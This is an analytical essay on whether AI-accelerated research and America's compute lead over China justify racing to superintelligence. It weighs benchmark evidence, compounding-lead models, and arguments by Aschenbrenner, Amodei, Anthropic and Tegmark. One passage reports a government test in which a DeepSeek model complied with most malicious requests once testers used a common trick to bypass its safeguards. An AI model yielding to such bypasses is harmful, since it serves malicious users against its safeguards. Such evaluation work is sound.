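*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a controlled test of how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It has eight unpublished tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried them out on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of computing time. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best of them.

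The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to get equally good results, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A laboratory whose AI chooses experiments twice as well gains about as much as if its chips ran twice as fast.

These gains may not carry over to a real laboratory. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. In real research, nobody supplies a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four of the tasks, efficiency fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure. They also found no component new to the literature in 540 submissions by models. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks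 may not require invention.

The models improved mainly at using known techniques. In runs less than half as efficient as the experts', most submissions only tuned a standard recipe. In the more efficient runs, most combined several published techniques. Before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, submissions rarely changed the structure of a published technique. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if sustaining the trend starts to require new ideas. Their results suggest that current models are very good at searching quickly among known techniques, but give no evidence that the models can invent new ones. Such searching may be enough to double the pace for a while, since much human research also consists of combining and tuning known techniques.

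Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, using OpenAI's own code as the test text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed.

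AI-driven research is only one possible explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, but warns that the sample of test text was small. Loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. A sevenfold change in loss therefore doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

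The METR assessment is the best evidence that AI now speeds up AI research substantially, and the other results are consistent with it. None of them shows that the process can continue without people, or that it favours the country with more chips.

### Would the lead widen?

Anthropic argues that a compute lead would turn into lasting power over rivals, because "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Those algorithms produce better models, which help find the next improvements.

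Under Cotra's assumptions, a country with 12 times its rival's compute for experiments and equally good researchers should make discoveries about 3.5 times as fast (the square root of 12). Once AI does the research, labour also depends on chips, so the advantage could approach 12 times before diminishing returns set in. Better models add to this advantage. If experimental efficiency really does double every three months, a country whose models are three months behind gets half as much out of each hour on the same chip.

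AI Futures Project models an extreme case in which near-superintelligent AI multiplies research talent a thousandfold, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers. Limited compute for experiments holds the speedup in progress to 25-fold. A leader that reached this point nine months before its rival could still make almost 19 years of progress at the earlier pace before the rival got there. A lead of a few months could therefore become decisive if the speedup came suddenly and nothing leaked.

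Both conditions are doubtful. Research has sped up gradually so far, and a follower a few months behind can expect much of the same speedup a few months later. AI Futures Project itself calls algorithmic secrets "leaky". Companies learn from one another's papers and finished models, and hire one another's staff. A government could isolate researchers on a guarded base without phones, but many would quit.

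A rival can also steal the model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale whose top level means resisting the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. A theft could erase the capability lead overnight, but the thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and improve it, so the compute lead would keep some of its value.

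It is also unclear how long AI can go on speeding up research without a matching increase in chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a lack of experimental compute would stop the process early, but that the shortage could still become a constraint later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. If a bottleneck did appear, rivals could not use AI labour to make up for missing chips, which would protect the American lead. But the leader's own progress would slow too, making a sudden leap less likely and giving rivals more time to respond.

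### From better AI to dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in no state's interest, including the likely winner's. They assume for the sake of argument that powerful AI is coming soon, but question whether building it first would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level, the leader can dominate anyone one level behind. They think it may take a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. If so, a follower that stays one level behind would remain safe however far both countries advance. The lead-time formula partly supports this view, because the gap in effective compute stays the same as long as algorithms spread. To get from one level ahead to 15, the leader would need to keep its algorithms secret for a long time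 or have a lead that compounds strongly.

They also cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which makes quick military dominance look unlikely. Military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. Even a brilliantly designed drone has to be manufactured, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

Full recursive self-improvement could still give the leading country a large advantage over its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would raise the risk of losing control of the AI, and a state that doesn't control its AI can't use it to dominate anyone. This is reasonable, but it shows only that a sprint might fail, and a government that trusted its engineers to keep control could still decide to take that risk.

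They model the choice as a game between two states. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one state and have no other meaning.

| Outcome | Value according to supporters of racing | Value according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

If each outcome is worth what supporters of racing assume, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because it raises the risk of war and leaves less time to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. They also assign a lower value to racing alone because a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters believe. Under these revised values, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

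That conclusion depends on an exact tie between racing alone and mutual restraint. If racing alone is even slightly better, racing is once more the best choice whatever the rival does. In this game the dangers of a mutual race are not enough to remove the temptation, so the case against racing has to rest on doubts about a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make two further arguments that the table leaves out. The first is that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. The second is that a race that ended in human extinction could be worse than a rival's victory, in which case racing might be a mistake even against a rival who is certain to race.

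Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to dominance. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do it. Superintelligence would have to completely remove a rival's ability to threaten such retaliation. If a rival launched 200 warheads, for example, and American defences stopped 99 percent of them, two would still get through. The United States would also have to trust its defences without ever having tested them against a real attack.

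Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to make missiles and submarines easier to find, and they think swarms of autonomous weapons might knock out command systems before a rival could respond. But the leader would need time to build and deploy the sensors and weapons. The rival could use that time to build more missiles or hide them better, especially if its own AI were only slightly behind the leader's. A superintelligence might find a way around these obstacles that no human has thought of, but a government deciding whether to sprint could not count on it.

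A state could dominate its rival economically without disarming it. Anthropic expects advanced AI to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in many technologies. It also warns that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster throughout its economy and security services. A much richer United States would have more influence over China, but it would still face Chinese nuclear weapons.

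*Why America Wins*, an essay by AI Futures Project, is far more optimistic about what chips can achieve. It focuses on how much compute a single project can gather. In its scenario, China pools two-thirds of its chips, or 10 percent of the world's compute, in one national project. American chips remain divided among companies, but the leading company still has 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute. A larger supply of Chinese researchers would not make up the difference, because if a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, a two- to fourfold increase does very little. With mediocre enforcement of the chip controls, America's lead would be slight in 2027 and close to zero by 2030, whereas robust enforcement would give it a strong lead in 2027 that lasts until 2035 or beyond. The essay concludes that if AI progress in the next few years determines the future, small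 differences in enforcement could decide whether America or China dominates it completely.

The essay makes a good case that China would struggle to overtake the United States, and its forecast that Chinese models would trail by three to six months has held up fairly well. The case for domination is much weaker. On the essay's own figures, the leading American project would have 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the Chinese one, which amounts to a lead of less than three months at G = 24. The essay doesn't explain how the winner would overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, and it assumes that near-term AI progress could be decisive, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. AI Futures Project would prefer that both countries stop racing and agree on rules.

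For readers who doubt that AI will be so important, AI Futures Project argues more modestly that advanced chips also help to build narrower military systems. Anthropic gives an example from hacking. Its Claude Mythos Preview model, released to selected partners in April 2026, can independently find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had a comparable tool to find and repair the flaws. A head start of a few months could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it lasts only until the other side has a similar model.

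## Why do some argue that democracies should build and use a commanding lead?

A head start of a few months soon runs out, so some writers want democracies to build a much longer one together and hold it. Supporters of these coalition lead strategies make three arguments, often together. The denial argument is that authoritarian states must not reach superintelligence first. The leverage argument is that a large lead would get rivals to accept the coalition's terms. The buffer argument is that a wide gap gives developers time for the safety work that a close race pushes them to skimp on.

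The arguments require leads of different sizes. For denial, democracies can stay ahead by any margin that matters militarily. For a buffer, the lead has to last at least as long as the delay it makes possible. Leverage requires the largest lead, because the rival has to give up hope of catching up.

### Keeping authoritarian states from getting there first

Aschenbrenner made the denial argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, draws on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.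 He thinks it might even defeat a nuclear deterrent if tiny drones sabotaged the launchers while robot factories built thousands of interceptors for every missile.

The Gulf War is an imperfect guide because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had spent years building its equipment before the fighting began.

Aschenbrenner also fears what a dictator could do at home. Robot police and soldiers would obey without question, so a ruler would no longer have to worry about coups or uprisings, and a tyranny could become permanent. He prefers democracy because he thinks nobody knows the right values, so it is safer to trust systems that can correct their mistakes. He says this preference doesn't depend on democracy having better values.

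Amodei tied the argument to chips in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American ones. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have enough chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might use AI to build better AI and make their lead last. Amodei thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

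The distinction between those two scenarios has since become less clear. China already has millions of chips, but many companies share them, so the important number now is how many a single Chinese developer can gather.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued against relying on existing defences. Powerful AI might blind the satellites that detect nuclear launches, or let one country take over another through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Countermeasures against AI-designed drones or cyberattacks would need AI of similar power. Even under a balance of power, each autocracy could still use AI against its own people. Amodei therefore wanted democracies to sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He conceded that this could hold China back for only a few years, until it built enough chips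 of its own, but he expected those years to be the critical ones.

Writers for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, call it a fallacy that denying China American chips keeps the United States ahead. The small gap between Chinese and American models partly supports this view. Supporters of denial reply that nobody has tried it properly, since Chinese laboratories kept getting American chips through smugglers and foreign data centres. Whichever side is right, a policy meant to slow China doesn't settle how fast American laboratories should go.

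### Bringing rivals to terms

Amodei made the leverage argument most clearly in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. He credited a forthcoming RAND paper with roughly the same strategy.

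The coalition would use its military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually do better by giving up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

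Aschenbrenner proposes a similar bargain but is more exact about its timing. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

Beijing seems to have little reason to agree. A coalition strong enough to dictate terms could also break its promises later, and nobody could stop it. The terms also look threatening to a one-party state. Amodei hopes that democracies will use superior AI to open channels of information that autocracies can't block, and his 2026 essay recommends that democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Aschenbrenner promises non-interference, but in an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he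 counted the survival of the Chinese Communist Party among the stakes ("whether the CCP survives"). Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that signing would put their rule at risk.

The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. Aschenbrenner calls American-led non-proliferation the only path "that's been shown to work", but it worked mainly on countries that had no nuclear weapons. It did not persuade the Soviet Union or China to give theirs up, and this bargain depends most on China's agreement.

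Aschenbrenner argues that a rival certain to lose has no better option than to accept a deal. But such a rival might instead attack before the lead becomes permanent. He recognises this danger, and wants to offer a deal partly to avoid last-ditch sabotage.

Anthropic makes a more modest claim about leverage in its *2028* paper. It hopes that a large lead would help Washington win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade, and make talks on AI safety more productive. This claim doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage, and it is easier to believe because states often bargain from strength without dominating anyone.

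An agreement between equals would avoid the problem of one-sided terms, but Aschenbrenner considers it unstable. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating could gain little, whereas in AI a few months of secret work might be decisive. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he is too pessimistic about international collaboration and doesn't adequately consider a pause. His point about cheating is serious, but it assumes that a cheat could gain a decisive lead quickly, and an agreement could be designed to lengthen the time this would take.

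### Time to be careful

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a "healthy lead" of about two years so that it can "cash in" part of it. He imagines the country delaying for six months at a critical moment, or using a large share of its chips for safety research instead of new capabilities. A six-month delay would leave a country with a two-year lead still 18 months ahead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. He expects a country with only a two-month lead would rush ahead and accept the risk.

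In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that stopping AI development or slowing it substantially is untenable, because authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped. He favours "slight moderation" instead. He argues that export controls would hold China back for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably.

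Anthropic adds that a close race makes governments reluctant to regulate and companies quicker to release models without proper testing. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are good reasons to worry about Chinese safety practices, which strengthens the case for denial. But they don't show that the close race caused the poor practices, and the buffer argument depends on that causal link.

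A lead over China also doesn't reduce competition among American companies. If one of them spends six months on safety, another can pass it, so without some arrangement to prevent this, they may all be afraid to use the time the country's lead gives them. Amodei wants a common legal framework to deal with this, and Aschenbrenner wants the companies to merge into one project.

The physicist Max Tegmark doubts that any realistic buffer would be long enough. In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 reply to the entente proposal, he calls the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. He thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so everyone would lose, including the winner. If the West scaled quickly, he expects China would too, and both would skimp on safety. Tegmark would let companies build "tool AI", controllable systems for specific jobs, as fast as they liked. For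 AGI he would demand numerical safety guarantees like those regulators require for nuclear reactors, even if that meant waiting decades.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that people could lose control of advanced AI, but they disagree with him about whether a year or two of extra work would help much and what China would do in the meantime. Tegmark expects China to restrict uncontrollable AI in its own interest, as it regulates drugs and aircraft. A reader who replied to his essay thought the main question was whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who considers permanent tyranny a much greater risk than losing control will accept a good deal of haste to prevent tyranny.

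In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) side with Tegmark. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Drawing on Aschenbrenner and Amodei, they describe a "US National Project" that races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They rate its risks of war, loss of control and permanent bad government as high, and only the risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders as low. These ratings are their own judgments and fit Aschenbrenner's plan better than Amodei's, which has no national project.

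### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* paper, from May 2026, combines all three arguments. It forecasts AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028 and describes two ways the world might look by then.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. When an American laboratory makes a big advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Security teams in democracies use the time to repair weaknesses in their networks. Chinese AI companies sell to few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. Other countries want to join the side with the best AI. This enlarges the coalition and the market for American products, which strengthens the lead.

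In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese laboratories have kept copying American models and renting American chips, and Washington has relaxed its controls. China adopts its slightly weaker models faster than democracies adopt theirs, and its military hackers break into important infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, offering cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. China can export the chips for these data centres because American chips meet much of its domestic demand.

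Anthropic makes three requests of policymakers to bring about the first future:

- Stop chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking tools and their servicing, and pay for more enforcement.
- Punish distillation, make clear in law that it is illegal, and help American laboratories share information about it with one another and with the government.
- Promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers can't gain a foothold abroad.

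The US government has since met part of the first request with its November 2026 rule on remote access. For now, the gap between the two countries' models looks more like the second future than the first.

Anthropic says it is misleading to call the contest a race, because there is no finish line at which one side conclusively wins. It expects a lasting competition in model quality, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability, with model quality the most important. That is a reason not to gamble everything on one push. But it is in tension with Anthropic's claim that 2026 may be a once-in-a-generation chance to "lock in" a lead. If a lead in AI compounds, whoever is ahead when the compounding begins may stay ahead, and governments would then have as much reason to hurry as if there were a finish line.

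Both of the paper's futures also leave out two important possibilities, that AI might not do what its owners want and that China might attack a rival that is pulling away. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, accuses Anthropic of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence".

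### Which of these plans call for a sprint?

Aschenbrenner's plan comes closest to a sprint to superintelligence. In *The Project*, another essay in his series, he predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also calls it the only sane option and wants the project to use every chip it can find.

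Few people openly call for acceleration, but Croucher (2026) does in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, which Newsweek published in November 2026. Croucher argues that each chip matters more as AI takes over more of the research, so the United States should build faster at home, guard its chips, and use the wider lead to gain time for safety.

The table compares each text with the three marks of a sprint.

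| Text | One urgent project? | Speed before caution? | Dominance as a stated aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes, led by the government | Fast overall, with pauses for safety if the lead allows | Yes |
| Amodei, October 2024 | No | Wants to scale quickly | Yes, military superiority |
| Amodei, January 2025 | No, several companies | Leaves the trade-off aside | Partly: hopes for a "commanding" lead |
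| Amodei, January 2026 | No | No, favours slight moderation | Partly: wants enough power to contain autocracies |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | No | No | Partly: wants a "commanding" lead |
| Croucher, November 2026 | No | Wants both more speed and more safety | No, wants to keep an edge |

Aschenbrenner recommends sprinting to build a lead, then using some of that lead to slow down. Amodei's 2024 proposal has elements of both a sprint and a lasting lead. His later essays and the *2028* paper recommend a lasting lead, and by January 2026 he was defending it largely as a way to gain time. The policy Croucher calls a "sprint" has few features of one.

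Building faster, as Croucher proposes, may widen the gap with China, but it also brings dangerous systems closer. The larger lead helps only if American developers later slow down, and someone would have to decide when.

### Who inside the coalition would hold the power?

A commanding lead for democracies would in practice put a few officials or company heads in control of extremely powerful systems. Aschenbrenner thinks the government is a safer choice than a company. He compares putting a chief executive in charge of superintelligence to putting one in command of the nuclear arsenal, and thinks such a person might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested. He would add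 Senate confirmation for the leaders of a government project and a pact with allies modelled on the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their wartime work on the bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent.

But one of these safeguards, that officers might refuse an order, fails on Aschenbrenner's own account of AI. He fears dictators with robot armies because such armies would never refuse, and a democratic government with the same armies would no longer depend on officers either. His plan therefore relies heavily on courts, legislators and allies, who would have to keep up with a secret and very fast-moving project. Barnett and Scher count "authoritarian power grabs" among the ways a national project could fail.

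A writer for Current Affairs, an American political magazine, objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The writer points out that Amodei is offering powerful AI to a military whose commander "just invaded one sovereign country".

Amodei sees part of this problem. He ranks the CCP first among the actors most likely to abuse AI, democracies with advanced AI second and AI companies fourth. He warns that AI tools need so few people to run them that a government could get around the usual checks. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive should help to oversee autonomous weapons. His general rule is that democracies may use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That rule works only if it is well enforced,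 and Amodei says that some democracies' existing safeguards are already eroding.

### The companies' own interest

Companies that would profit from a commanding American lead are among its most vocal advocates. Tegmark notes that tobacco and oil companies also found creative arguments against regulation, though he leaves open whether the case for scaling quickly is another such argument. All three requests in the *2028* paper would help Anthropic's business, and none would limit what the company itself may build. Chip controls and a ban on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and support for exports would bring it customers.

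A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and there are commercial motives on the other side too. Jensen Huang argues for selling chips to China, which would benefit Nvidia. Amodei says people warned him that criticising government policy could bring Anthropic unfavourable treatment. Any harm to the company was hard to see, since its value rose more than sixfold in the first year he did so.

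Anthropic's stance on policies that would restrain it along with its rivals is a better test of its motives. Amodei was already asking for regulation of AI companies in January 2026, and that autumn he called for the whole American industry to slow down. Self-interest doesn't easily explain that request, although a company near the front has less to lose than its challengers if everyone slows down.

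## Do US officials and AI companies reason from the chip lead to a sprint?

American officials often mention the country's AI lead over China. Most talk about protecting it, usually by keeping chips out of China, and President Trump has also given it as a reason not to slow down. The closest thing to an official call for a sprint came from an advisory commission in 2024, and the government has not publicly taken up its plan.

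### From chip controls to a proposed Manhattan Project

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, including advanced chips. It had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies. The first broad chip controls followed three weeks after the speech. Sullivan set no upper limit on the lead, but he was talking about chips and other basic technologies, more than two months before ChatGPT came out.

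Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, says the "real cause" of the 2022 export controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes Miller and argues that after ChatGPT, delaying China by a few years seemed enough for American firms to reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent, decisive advantage. It argues that this thinking led to the tighter rules of 2023 and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

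If that is right, people in the Biden administration did reason from the chip lead to something like a sprint. But Brookings infers the motive from the policies and does not quote an official who stated it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) offers a narrower reading. It infers that one aim of the diffusion rule was to concentrate the compute for training the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries. That would not have put the chips into a single project.

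The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came much closer to a sprint in November 2024, when it recommended its programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, for "racing to" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill an order before other customers' orders. However, the commission can only advise Congress and has no power to spend money or allocate chips itself.

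### Winning a race while selling chips

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. At the launch, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", according to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* (2025). The plan opens with his call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

One of the orders he signed that day gives a better idea of what he meant by winning. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes a programme to sell allies and partners complete packages of American hardware, models and applications, within the export controls. The aim was for other countries to run their economies on American products, whereas a country preparing to reach superintelligence alone would want to keep its best hardware at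 home.

In November 2025 the administration launched the Genesis Mission, the federal AI programme that most resembles the commission's proposal. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform that helps run experiments. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) likened the mission's scale to that of the Manhattan Project. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) called the mission "a historic mobilization of resources" and compared it to the Apollo programme.

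Genesis resembles a sprint to superintelligence mostly in its publicity. It uses the government's own laboratories and supercomputers, whereas private companies own most American AI compute. Its stated fields include biotechnology, manufacturing and quantum science, and nothing in its stated purpose makes it a sprint now. But research on AI could also count as scientific discovery, so the programme might one day contribute to a sprint.

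In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Sullivan, by then out of office, told The New York Times that the decision was "nuts" and that the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". The conditions Brookings lists are partly commercial. The US government takes 25 percent of the price, China may receive at most half as many chips as American customers buy, and sellers have to check who their customers are to prevent military use.

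This decision is hard to reconcile with a plan to reach superintelligence first and dominate China. It fits better with an ordinary wish for sales, tax revenue and influence over a big customer.

The same month, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of the United States, Japan, South Korea and other partners to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals through chips to data centres. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed it, argues in The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026) that the United States can stay ahead. Mines and chip factories take years to build, so Pax Silica makes more sense as preparation for a long contest than for a sprint over the next year or two, although a sprinting country would also want secure supplies.

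### Does chip policy depend on how near superintelligence is?

A month after the H200 announcement, Sullivan and Tal Feldman published an article in Foreign Affairs that makes chip policy depend largely on whether AI progress will "accelerate toward superintelligence" or "plateau for an extended period". By Brookings' account, their case for strict controls also relies on the judgments that rivals could not quickly imitate such advanced AI and that China is racing at full speed. If progress does accelerate and both judgments are correct, Sullivan and Feldman say, Washington should tighten its controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

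Brookings accepts that the answer depends on the forecast, but its own forecast is the opposite. In February 2026 it saw signs that scaling had stopped producing large improvements. New models brought modest gains on a few tests, and the leading ones had become hard to tell apart in practice. Brookings expected future progress to come from useful applications such as coding and legal tools, where Chinese companies could compete. Zhipu's GLM-5, for instance, had coding abilities similar to those of American models and relied entirely on Chinese chips. Brookings therefore concluded that under strict controls, American suppliers would lose the top end of the world's largest chip market and the country would gain little.

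The forecast of a plateau now looks wrong. OpenAI's pretraining figures and METR's assessment of Anthropic have both since pointed to faster progress. Applied to this newer evidence, Brookings' reasoning tends to support tighter controls.

Its remarks about imitation are better supported. Chinese models have stayed within three to nine months of American ones, which is also a problem for Sullivan and Feldman's case. If a rival could copy a superintelligent system within months, strict controls would gain less time than the two hope, although the rival would still need chips to run its copy.

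Even a correct forecast would answer only part of the question. Sullivan and Feldman ask how tightly the United States should hold on to its chips, and people who agree on that can disagree about how fast to build AI. Amodei and Croucher both want America to guard its chips, but Amodei wants legal limits on how fast AI is developed, while Croucher wants it developed faster.

### Two camps in Washington

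Rhodium Group describes a related disagreement in chip policy over whether full recursive self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects.

Anthropic and many China hawks believe the approach to full recursive self-improvement may take only months, so the United States has a short time to use its compute lead, and any delay in tightening controls gives up part of that lead. They also want strict controls because, if the technology is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down as well. Some of those who expect a short window therefore want to use it to go slower.

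Jensen Huang and other prominent technology figures belong to the second camp. They treat recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI, and they would rather keep China dependent on American compute than push it to build its own. They have little reason to sprint to superintelligence because they don't expect it to be decisive, though they may still want fast progress for ordinary business reasons.

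Rhodium points out that both camps' policies involve tradeoffs. The hawks give up Chinese revenue, and some would also give up speed. The other camp gives up tighter controls, betting that China's dependence will one day provide leverage.

Several US officials took a hawkish line on China and AI in the summer of 2026. In June, at a Hudson Institute event on export controls, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" of the AI contest and China the "supervillain". Senator Jim Banks, also a Republican, called it a "moral race" that the country must not lose. Two days earlier Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had said that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*).

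This language is warlike, but the policy that followed was defensive. Feith, writing for the same institute, argues that America's advantage in compute will last only if the government preserves it. He thinks the Trump administration had let enforcement slacken. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July, Congress was working on new bills to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking tools.

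In November, Bessent acted on his fear that China would overtake the United States. Rhodium says that his Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule on remote access, although the Commerce Department issued it. He had also pressed for months for restrictions on Megaspeed. Both measures limit Chinese compute, which is a way for the United States to stay ahead without speeding up its own AI development.

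The other camp has not lost, since Huang has returned to Nvidia after resigning. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (The Straits Times, 2026) called him the AI industry's "biggest champion". David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, presented the resignation as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. Rhodium expects policy to depend on where Trump ends up between the two camps.

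### Trump's refusal to slow down

Trump does not fully agree with either camp. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed. A day later, a reporter asked Trump whether AI companies should slow down or face regulation. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

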